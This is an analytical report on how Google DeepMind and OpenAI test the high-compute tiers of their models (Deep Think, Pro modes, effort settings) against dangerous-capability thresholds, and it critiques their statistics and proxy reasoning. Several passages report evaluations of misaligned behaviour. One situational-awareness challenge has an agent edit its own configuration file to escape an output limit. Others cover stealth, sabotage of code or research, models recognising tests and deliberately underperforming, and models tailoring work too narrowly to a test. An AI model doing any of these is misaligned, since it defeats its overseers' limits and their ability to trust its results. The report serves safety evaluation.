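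In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the Critical Capability Level. It did not describe that analysis in the passage announcing the result. By then, Google had revised its framework to base the CBRN level on how much additional harm a model could be expected to cause in specified scenarios. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it scored better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions. Comparing the two models' verdicts therefore doesn't show which was more dangerous.

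Google tested the model for CBRN risks for some weeks or months, found enough to worry about, and sold it with extra safeguards while the slower analysis continued. A developer that fears testing a top tier will cause a long delay could do the same, as long as the safeguards are good enough to cover the worse of the possible results.

### Extra training or extra thinking?

Deep Think appeared in the Gemini app as a setting that subscribers could switch on with 2.5 Pro selected, but it changed more than the thinking time. Google's launch announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, says that the model explored many ideas in parallel and had more time to think, and that Google used new reinforcement learning techniques to encourage it to use the longer reasoning. The model card adds that the model had access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

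This training seems to come from Google's work on the IMO. In July 2025, a slower version of Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe the same extra training in nearly the same words as the card, and Google called the public model a "variation" of the IMO model.

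Extra inference compute can produce gains of this size without any training. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the ordinary 2.5 Pro and changed only how they ran it. They found that the model almost always used all 32,768 of its thinking tokens on a first attempt at an IMO problem, which was too few to finish. So they asked it to review and improve its own solution, which gave it another 32,768 tokens. The model then checked the proof step by step, reported the errors and corrected them, and repeated this until the proof passed the check five times or the system stopped without accepting it.

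With this procedure, repeated when necessary, 2.5 Pro solved five of the six IMO problems, or 85.7%, compared with 31.6% without the procedure and 60.7% for Deep Think. MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests, later ran the same system on a contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for 2.5 Pro alone.

The advantage shrank on other problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports how human experts graded proofs from all the relevant systems on two sets of 30 olympiad-style problems. The advanced set included 18 newly written problems:

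| System | Basic set | Advanced set | New problems in the advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure | 69.5% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Gold-medal version of Deep Think | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

On the basic set, the procedure alone achieved half of Deep Think's gain over 2.5 Pro. It achieved about a third of the gain on the advanced set and a tenth on the new problems. The rest did not necessarily come from training, because Deep Think may have used more compute than the procedure did, or used it better. The gold-medal version reasoned for hours, which might explain its lead over the public version, but Google has not said that the two share the same weights, so training might also explain it.

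Epoch AI tested the public model on mathematics in a study that Google paid for, though Epoch kept editorial control. On FrontierMath, Epoch's own set of difficult problems, Deep Think set records of 29% on the three easier tiers and 10% on the hardest. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributes the progress mainly to better knowledge of the relevant mathematics and more precise calculation. Better knowledge suggests that the progress came from training, since thinking for longer doesn't teach a model new facts. This is weak evidence, though, because a model with more time may also make better use of what it already knows.

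Google could have separated the two causes by also testing the newly trained model with ordinary thinking time and the old 2.5 Pro with Deep Think's parallel thinking. Running these tests on the multiple-choice biology questions alone would have shown which cause mattered more in the domain where the verdict changed. Each might have had little effect by itself. The new training was meant to make the model better at using long reasoning, so part of the gain probably depended on both.

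The cause of the capability gain did not matter for Google's own decision, because Google was about to sell a more capable system and had to know whether it was dangerous. It does matter when other people use Deep Think as a precedent. OpenAI's reason for not testing o3-pro was that it ran on the same model as o3, and Google could not have made that argument for a model with new training. Deep Think is therefore not evidence that extra inference compute alone can push a model over an alert threshold. The case does show that a developer can present a newly trained model to customers as a mode of the old one.

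### What Google tested and what it released

The tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think. Google lists two differences in the released version, which has a slightly different prompt to guide the model's thinking and a serving set-up changed to handle long outputs better. Google did not believe that either difference meaningfully affected its assessment.

That is probably right about the prompt. The second difference deserved a quick check, because the test version's scores would be too low if it sometimes failed on long outputs, and a top tier is meant to produce long outputs. Repeating the automated tests on the final version would have been enough. Google similarly tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro in full, then ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version.

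On the day of the launch, Google gave the slower, gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The card covers the faster public Deep Think model. On the advanced proofs, the slower version scored 28 points higher than the public Deep Think model, which in turn scored 20 points higher than 2.5 Pro. Access for a small group carries far less risk than public release, so separate published tests may not have been urgent. But if a 20-point gain on these proofs goes with differences large enough for a full evaluation, the August results would be a poor basis for selling the slower version to everyone.

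Outsiders could do little to fill such gaps. Deep Think had no public API at launch, so Epoch AI ran all of FrontierMath by hand through the app. Epoch believed this was the most thorough outside evaluation yet of a high-compute setting, but the evaluation covered only mathematics.

### Why some scores hardly moved

Deep Think's gains were large in mathematics, programming contests and Humanity's Last Exam, but small in most of the safety tests. One explanation is how the safety tests were scored. Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of 10 or more attempts succeeded, so a model could become more reliable without scoring higher. The same is true of OpenAI's pass@12 scores and of RE-Bench, where the score on most tasks comes from the best of many runs.

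The hard challenges left more room for improvement, but there were too few of them to measure it. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving a challenge within 10 attempts. The difference between solving one of 13 challenges and solving three could easily be due to luck alone. Google could have shown more about what the top tier added by reporting the success rate per attempt, which it could calculate from its existing runs.

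Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the gains were also uneven within mathematics. On olympiad-style problems that ask only for a final answer, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports 71.8% for Deep Think and 68.2% for 2.5 Pro, a much smaller gap than on the proofs. Google's extra training included theorem-proving data, which may be why proofs improved so much more. That kind of training would help less with breaking into a simulated server.

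This unevenness makes it risky to choose in advance which domains to retest. Cybersecurity was the obvious choice based on 2.5 Pro's results, since it was the only domain where the standard tier had reached an alert threshold. A developer that retested only cybersecurity would have found modest gains and no change in the verdict, and would have missed the new CBRN warning.

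## GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro: selected tests of the top tier

Six days after Google released Deep Think with a full set of tests, OpenAI released GPT-5 and its top tier, GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI had published no tests of o3-pro two months earlier, but it tested GPT-5 Pro in biology and relied mostly on the standard tier's results in other areas. It took a similar approach in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which narrowly beat an expert baseline that the standard GPT-5.5 had missed.

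### The "strong proxies" argument

A system card reports tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests and admits when it has failed at a task. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI did not rerun the behaviour tests on Pro. It called the standard tier's results "strong proxies" for Pro's, reasoning that Pro is the same model with parallel test-time compute.

That is a fair reason to expect each line of reasoning inside Pro to refuse about as often as the standard tier does. But Pro's final answer also depends on how the system chooses among or combines those lines, which OpenAI does not explain in the card. On one set of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with non-violent crime, the standard tier responded safely 99.5% of the time. If Pro drew 16 independent answers to each prompt, the chance that at least one was unsafe could be as high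 as 1 − 0.995^16, or about 8%. Pro would then be safer than the standard tier if its selector favoured safe answers, but could be up to 15 times more likely to respond unsafely if the selector favoured the answer closest to what the user asked for. OpenAI could have checked this by running the same automated tests on Pro.

OpenAI handled the capability tests differently. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology with or without parallel compute, but still measured Pro on the biology tests because, it said, parallel compute can raise some scores and the standard tier was already near the High threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI placed the standard tier below High and did not describe a separate run of Pro.

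### How GPT-5 Pro did in biology

OpenAI published the biology scores as charts, and its comments on them do not single out Pro. If its statements about "all models" include Pro, they put limits on Pro's scores:

| Biology test | Limits on GPT-5 Pro's score |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the median expert's 22.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert's 42% |
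| Practical know-how, multiple choice | Between 63% and 80%, and no higher than o3 |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | No higher than the standard tier, which beat o3 by one point |

The last row suggests that parallel compute did not help with unpublished procedures, where the answers are free-form advice that a selector cannot easily judge. The first two rows are too imprecise to show whether Pro gained anything.

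The outside biology tests did not include the Pro setting. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the standard tier and a version trained to refuse less, both through OpenAI's API. OpenAI offered the Pro setting in ChatGPT.

OpenAI had already put GPT-5 in the High category, so Pro's results could not have moved it there. They could still have shown whether Pro was close to Critical or needed stronger safeguards than the standard tier.

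### What OpenAI measured for GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI published no such results for GPT-5.4 Pro, but seven weeks later it reported selected tests of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it again generally treats the standard tier's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but says it tested Pro separately where the setting could "materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

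This reason is broader than the one OpenAI gave for GPT-5, since a setting might call for new safeguards even if the model is nowhere near a threshold. It is also harder for outsiders to check than a published score, which they can compare with a threshold. To decide where to test Pro, OpenAI has to guess what the tests would find, and outsiders cannot easily tell why it expected parallel compute to matter on one test and not on another.

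The card and the PDF that OpenAI published at launch give four numerical results for Pro, all in biology:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's level for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | A rise of 30 points |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
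| Designing DNA sequences | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

The first row gives no credit for questions that a model refused to answer.

The clearest gain was in biochemistry, where switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro added 6.94 points, about five times the 1.35 points that GPT-5.5 gained over GPT-5.4 Thinking. Yet OpenAI ran its full suite of tests on GPT-5.5 because it was a new model, while it normally covers the switch to Pro by proxy. The biochemistry pattern did not hold on simulated networks, where GPT-5.5 completed 93% of the scenarios without the Pro setting, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

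OpenAI had decided in advance that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. It measures the jump by subtracting one score from the other, so Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.29 points, well below the threshold. Measured as a relative increase, the same gain would have been 27%, close to the threshold. If OpenAI compares each release only with the one before, four successive gains of eight points would add up to 32 without triggering an investigation.

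The test's questions cover subjects such as chemical reactions and protein structure. OpenAI regards ability in these subjects as correlated with biological risk rather than dangerous in itself, so a seven-point gain does not show that Pro would be more useful to someone making a weapon.

Pro gained little or nothing in the other two rows. In the protein test, the model gets five similar candidates, only one of which binds to the target, along with their predicted structures, a computer and a browser. The standard tier almost never succeeds, so parallel attempts are likely to add very little, and Pro's score of zero is unsurprising. In the DNA test, the model tries to beat a simple, freely available design program. Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 is about 15 of the 550 tasks, which could be chance.

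These two tests may be more useful than the others for judging Pro. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, so the open question was whether Pro might reach Critical. OpenAI's next system card listed both tests as evidence about the Critical threshold, and Pro scored far below the level for concern on each.

### Hacking and AI research

OpenAI did not run GPT-5.5 Pro on its professional capture-the-flag challenges because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. That was reasonable, because when the standard tier already scores close to the maximum, the test cannot show how much better the top tier is or provide evidence that it is safe.

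OpenAI did run GPT-5.5 Pro on CVE-Bench, the consistency test on web applications that it had also used for GPT-5.2. It averaged the results of three single attempts at each of 34 challenges. If Pro's main advantage is greater reliability, this test should show it. OpenAI reports only that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models.

The results table for simulated networks has no column for Pro. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 trials, so Pro could have added only one. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so here too the open question was whether more compute could raise it to Critical.

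In another test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a research system that could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and had it look for attacks on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The system independently checked each claimed attack. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and sometimes gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue and how to develop them, while the breadth of the search was less of a problem.

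This is probably stronger evidence for ruling out Critical than a run of GPT-5.5 Pro would have been, because the system had far more time than a Pro answer takes and a reliable way to check its work. A developer that tests the standard model with this much compute has less need to test each commercial setting separately. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5's scores on the institute's hacking tasks were still rising at the largest token budgets it tried.

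AI self-improvement was the only category in which OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below High, so it was the only one where a Pro result could have moved the model into High. OpenAI gives no Pro result for this category in its text, but it reports that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold, which it defines as the ability of a strong mid-career research engineer.

The standard scores alone do not show how much Pro could add. On the 20 research problems that OpenAI had also used for GPT-5.4, the best of the three models compared scored 5.8% with single attempts. With 16 attempts per problem and a perfect selector, the score would rise to 62% if every problem were equally hard, but only to about 10% if all the successes came from two problems. OpenAI would need to publish the success rate on each problem to show which figure is closer.

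### One question above the experts

The know-how test is the only one on which OpenAI reported that Pro passed a threshold that the standard tier missed. The 80% baseline, which o3 had also missed, comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the test has 60 questions, so Pro's score of 81.67% is 49 correct answers, one more than the baseline. OpenAI gave no confidence interval. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% interval is roughly 70% to 89%, so the result does not show that Pro is better than the experts. SecureBio ran each of its GPT-5 tests ten times and published the spread. Doing the same with Pro on the 60 multiple-choice questions would have shown how often it beat the baseline by luck.

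Refusals make the comparison even less certain. Models decline to answer some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct. This adjustment raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65% to 83.8%, a difference of about 11 questions. GPT-5.5 missed the baseline only on the unadjusted score. OpenAI's comments in the GPT-5.6 card imply that it scored more than 84.1% with the adjustment.

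Pro may therefore have crossed the threshold because it refused less often, rather than because it was more capable. If some parallel attempts refuse and others answer, a selector that prefers complete answers will turn some of the standard tier's refusals into correct replies. OpenAI left Pro out of the chart for this test and did not report its refusal rate. If fewer refusals do explain the result, it would be less worrying as a sign of new ability, but the standard tier's refusal rate would be a less reliable proxy for Pro's.

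### If GPT-5.5 had been below High

Crossing the threshold changed nothing in practice because GPT-5.5 already had the safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model. If OpenAI had classed the standard tier below High, the same score could have determined whether Pro needed those safeguards before release.

OpenAI's later method shows roughly how close the decision would have been. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI set an indicative threshold on each of four laboratory tests and treated the models as High after they passed three. By those thresholds, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on virology and unpublished procedures but failed the one on published procedures, so the outcome would have depended on the know-how test. With credit for refusals, GPT-5.5 would have passed three tests. Without it, GPT-5.5 would have passed two, and Pro would have passed three if it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on virology and unpublished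 procedures.

OpenAI counts tests when it classifies models, but it also considers outside assessments and studies of whether a model helps people do real laboratory work. Still, a difference of one question and a choice about how to score refusals could have separated the two tiers in the most easily compared evidence.

In that position, OpenAI could have applied the High safeguards to Pro alone. That would have been less burdensome than applying them to every user, and OpenAI later showed that it can vary safeguards within a model family. But users might match much of Pro's performance by calling the standard model repeatedly, without Pro's safeguards. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5 by giving the model the same classification in both settings.

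A score of 49 out of 60 would be weak evidence for reclassifying a whole model, though. The sensible first step would have been to repeat the test and examine the refusals, with the stronger safeguards in place on Pro until the results were clear, much as Google had done with Deep Think.

### From Pro tests to effort curves

OpenAI changed how it reports extra compute with GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It also introduced a "max" reasoning effort. Many of the capability results in the GPT-5.6 card are curves showing how each model's score changes as the model reasons for longer. They cover Sol, Terra and Luna, with no separate results for a Pro version.

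A curve of scores across effort settings is more informative than a score at one setting, because it shows whether the score is still rising at the highest setting and can reveal cases where more effort lowers it. In one test, models had five hours to improve a smaller language model, and OpenAI found that at higher effort they sometimes tailored their work too narrowly to the test and did worse.

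A nearly flat effort curve would be poor evidence that a parallel setting, such as a Pro mode, adds nothing. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared four thinking levels of GPT-5.5 and two Pro modes on questions about office documents. The heaviest thinking level used about twice as much compute as the lightest and scored less than one point higher. The stronger Pro mode scored 63.09%, about four points above the lightest level, and took 6.8 times as long to respond. Its confidence interval overlapped with that of the heaviest thinking level, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Because there are two Pro modes, a result for "GPT-5.5 Pro" may not cover everything sold under that name.

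A month later, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and the safety tests at the lowest setting, where most use takes place. This is a clearer policy than choosing a few tests for the top tier, at least for capabilities. OpenAI describes the maximum-effort results as an upper bound but also repeats its usual warning that all such results are a lower bound. Both can be true if the upper bound applies only to the effort settings on sale. It would not cover a parallel mode that OpenAI had left out of the tests.

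OpenAI also skipped one of the three biology tests for Critical in August. The models had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so under a majority rule the third could not change the outcome. By the same reasoning, evaluators of a Pro tier would start with the tests that could change a classification or a safeguard. For GPT-5.5 Pro, they would have favoured the Critical tests over another measurement of High.

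GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reported that a Pro version would be available to paying customers. The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity but does not mention the Pro version. Because Astra was already at Critical, a hacking test of Pro could not have raised the classification, but it could still show whether safeguards designed for Astra are strong enough for a version that uses more compute.

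In late September, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents, to the card. It describes dots as built on existing abilities and powered by Astra. The card's change log also lists an appendix for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but none for Astra Pro.

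## Gemini 3 Deep Think and the testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro at its highest setting

OpenAI tested the standard versions of its models first, then judged how far the results applied to the Pro versions. Google reversed this order in February 2026, running most of its threshold tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode and applying the results to the standard setting too. Google's approach is safer if a model is most dangerous at its highest reasoning setting, but that was not the case in Google's own hacking tests.

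### Two releases before the card

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 but held back its top tier, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* said that safety testers would get access before subscribers. AI Ultra subscribers got it on 4 December. According to eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* (2025), the release ended safety testing that had begun with the launch of Gemini 3, so the testing lasted about two weeks.

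On 12 February 2026, Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think under the same name. Subscribers could use it in the app, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it through the API. Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new standard tier, on 19 February.

The benchmark scores rose a great deal over these three months. The Deep Think scores come from Doshi (2025), *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, and from Google's upgrade announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering tasks* gives the scores for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro are those Mahajan and a co-author used in their comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro.

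| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, December | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1% | 45.1%, with code execution | 77.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 41.0% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by almost 40 points between December and February, but most of that probably came from a better underlying model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two share a model, the new model adds 46 points at the standard setting, and Deep Think adds only 7.5 more. As with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google presented a changed model to customers as a mode they already knew. This time the top tier also came out a week before the standard one, so there were no published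 standard-tier results to use as a proxy.

### What Google had published on the release days

No published threshold evaluation can be shown to have covered Deep Think on either release day. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology document for the February upgrade, covers benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, physics and chemistry but contains no safety tests. It does help readers interpret the advertised scores. For example, it shows that the 50.5% Google announced for Deep Think on a set of theoretical physics problems is a pass@8 score rather than a single-attempt one.

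Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers the testing of the December version of Deep Think in one sentence, which states that threshold tests in Deep Think mode gave results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The word "original" suggests that Google added this sentence after the first version of the card, but the addition has no date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, dates the card to 18 November, before subscribers had Gemini 3 Deep Think. The index has an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

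"Consistent" is also hard to interpret without scores. It could mean that Deep Think performed about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, or that it did noticeably better without crossing another threshold. The difference matters most in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, using up the margin Google relies on between rounds of testing.

Google may well have had good results on both days. It had said publicly that testers were at work, and a week is a short time to run a full evaluation from scratch, so at least some of the tests in the February card probably predate the upgrade. But subscribers and outside researchers could not check this when the product went on sale.

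### Testing at the highest setting

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". One round of tests on the top tier can cover the standard tier too, because if the top tier stays below an alert threshold, the standard tier must also be below it, provided that extra compute never reduces a model's ability. Testing only the standard tier could miss a top tier that is above the threshold.

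A finding that Deep Think had crossed a threshold would have been less useful, because Google would not have known whether the standard setting had crossed it too. Google would then have had to test that setting separately or apply the stronger safeguards to both.

The card gives a verdict in five domains. Google DeepMind treats two of them, harmful manipulation and misalignment, as exploratory or newer areas of testing. Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm.

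| Domain | Setting tested | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold for 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Deep Think | Accurate, occasionally actionable | Highly accurate and actionable, but incomplete at critical stages | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Both | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Better than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores given | Reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Deep Think | Odds ratio up to 3.6 | Odds ratio up to 3.6 | Not reached |
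| AI research | Deep Think | 1.04 on RE-Bench | 1.27 on RE-Bench | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Deep Think | 3 of 11 awareness challenges, 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Almost 100% success on three more awareness challenges, similar on stealth | Not reached |

The model did not reach a Critical Capability Level in any of them.

On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which a good human solution scores 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro did especially well at speeding up a training script. It cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind scores this at twice the human baseline. If the average again covers five tasks, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, the other four averaged about 1.09, so much of the overall gain came from this one task.

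Deep Think's share of that gain is unknown, because Google DeepMind changed the model and the setting together. The February card has no RE-Bench score for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its standard mode and no figure for the alert threshold. In November, Google DeepMind called Gemini 3 Pro's score "substantially below" that threshold, but the February card says only that the new score is below it.

The time limit could have lowered Deep Think's scores. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro two hours for each attempt, ran 24 attempts per task, and estimated the best score that 16 of them would produce. If it kept the same limit, a mode that thinks for longer before each action would have had time for fewer actions. A time limit can therefore make the score at the highest setting depend on how fast that setting runs.

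The misalignment results changed the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one of them, "max tokens", the agent has to produce a long output, but its configuration file allows only short ones, so it must notice the restriction and edit the file.

Google DeepMind still placed the model below the alert threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent. Its stealth had also hardly improved. According to Google DeepMind, a model needs both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert before it could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

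Extra thinking seems to have made no difference to how well Gemini manipulates people. To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people and measured their views on a topic before and after the experiment. Some talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The maximum odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 3.6, which means that if 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, about 47% of the chatbot users would. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode had the same maximum ratio.

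### Why Deep Think did worse at hacking

The February card compares the two settings of the same model only in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind reports that, after accounting for the cost of inference, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. The results did not suggest that Deep Think was more capable, even with a lot of inference compute.

Google DeepMind judges the danger by how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, so a setting that costs more to do the same job saves an attacker less. To estimate the reduction, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Specialists estimated what each phase had cost, and Google DeepMind estimated how much of the work AI could automate.

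A fair comparison gives both settings the same budget. Suppose one Deep Think attempt costs as much as ten standard attempts, and the standard setting solves a challenge 10% of the time. Ten independent standard attempts would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of at least one success. Deep Think would need a 65% success rate on its single attempt to match that. On a harder challenge, with a standard success rate of 1%, it would need about 9.6%, almost a tenfold improvement.

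Google DeepMind does not explain why Deep Think fell short, but the task suggests a likely reason. Choosing carefully among parallel ideas helps little when a model can try an attack and see whether it worked. Ten separate attempts also produce ten sets of information about the target that longer thinking cannot provide, such as which commands fail and which services respond.

Deep Think's lack of advantage even at high spending matters more for an attacker such as a government, which can ignore the cost. The published evidence for this finding is thin, because the card gives no scores, budgets or numbers of attempts. The tests may also have left little room for Deep Think to show an advantage. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's older set and none of the 13 in its newer set, which simulates complete attacks. If Gemini 3.1 Pro faced the same two sets,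 the older one was almost too easy to separate the settings and the newer one may have been too hard. Partial progress on the newer challenges would have been a better measure.

The result also applies only to Deep Think's way of using compute. Letting the standard setting take more actions in a longer run, or make more attempts from the beginning, could still make it much better at hacking.

The standard tier can also be more dangerous because it is easier to access. In February, any developer could call Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's API, while Deep Think's API was open only to selected applicants. Someone automating an attack needs many cheap, fast calls, so a somewhat weaker model with open API access could be more useful to them than a stronger one in an app.

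This weakens the assumption behind testing at the highest setting, at least outside cybersecurity, where Google DeepMind tested both settings. In the other four domains, the card attributes its results to Deep Think mode alone. The assumption is more plausible for biology questions, where careful reasoning helps and the model gets no feedback, than for long tasks with tools. Google DeepMind could easily have checked it by running the automated tests, such as RE-Bench and the multiple-choice biology questions, at both settings, since these tests need no human participants. Comparing the results would also have shown how much Deep Think contributed.

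### Why the CBRN warning went away

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN risk in August 2025. Six months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode did not, although it was a stronger model by almost every published measure. Between the two evaluations, Google changed how it defined the risk and how it tested for it.

In August, Google had asked how much a model could help with dangerous scientific procedures. The later definition is based on how much additional harm that help would cause. A model could therefore give excellent scientific help and stay below the level if the help is available elsewhere or doesn't remove the obstacles that stop most attackers.

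The tests of Gemini 3 Pro followed the new definition. Experts worked through scenarios in stages, with a summary for each stage of what an attacker could find on the internet alone. They found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers agreed that it could save time for people with technical training, but found that its value to people with less training was minimal and sometimes negative. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices had either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet.

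None of this suggests that the models had become less capable. Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant change on a virology troubleshooting test, and the descriptions in the two cards imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more actionable answers than Gemini 3 Pro. The new definition may still be better, because a threshold that treats helping a biologist work faster the same as enabling a mass killing will produce false alarms. But Google has not published an assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think against the new alert threshold. If that older model would also have fallen below it, the change of definition explains the missing warning. If not, the explanation must involve the newer models or the testing.

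In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that a model from Google's faster, less expensive line, introduced at $0.75 per million input tokens, had also reached the CBRN alert threshold. Some of the experts who tested the model obtained accurate, actionable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google DeepMind ruled out the Critical Capability Level with "reasonable confidence", partly because experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

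Google had revised its framework again by then, so the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is not clean either. Still, testing the top tier in February did not show what a cheap model would do in August. Results at the highest setting can cover the lower settings of the same model, but they no longer apply once the model changes.

### Deep Think in the newest cards

Google has not used the February card's method in all its later cards. Gemini 3.7 Flash lets users configure how much it thinks, but its card does not mention Deep Think or state which thinking setting produced the threshold results. The card reports that the model is stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness and similar on stealth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's published results on those tests came from Deep Think mode, so the comparison may be between a cheap model and an older model's top tier, but the card does not make this clear.

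The April 2026 version of Google's framework, which applied to Gemini 3.7 Flash, also added "tracked" capability levels to the Critical ones. One covers stealth and situational awareness, the area where Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved most. Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach that level. Google DeepMind found that the model could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.

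Google DeepMind's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* followed in October 2026. It has a general section on elicitation and separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation. Another section covers whether the model recognises CBRN tests and deliberately underperforms on them, which would undermine a result at any setting. Deep Think does not appear in any of the headings for the report's capability assessments.

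Google has since released a stronger Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Carbon, as a separate product. It went first to a group of cybersecurity defenders in late October. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google opened it to Ultra subscribers, businesses and paying developers on 10 November. Google DeepMind's index of model cards, with entries up to 5 November, includes Argon but not Carbon.

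## Adjustable effort settings and their effect on safety behaviour

Most of the top tiers described so far were named products with launch dates, which gave the developer an occasion to decide on new tests. In August 2026, OpenAI added a slider to ChatGPT that lets Plus and Pro subscribers choose how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol spends on a response. Subscribers can now switch from quick answers to long reasoning between questions, without any new release. The developer therefore has to know before launch how the model behaves across the whole range of effort settings, including its refusals, honesty, respect for limits and dangerous abilities.

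### The settings developers tested

OpenAI tested Sol's safety at the lowest effort setting on harmful requests, simulated conversations with users in distress, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model it replaced, on most kinds of harmful request, but not on gore or sexual content. It did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users.

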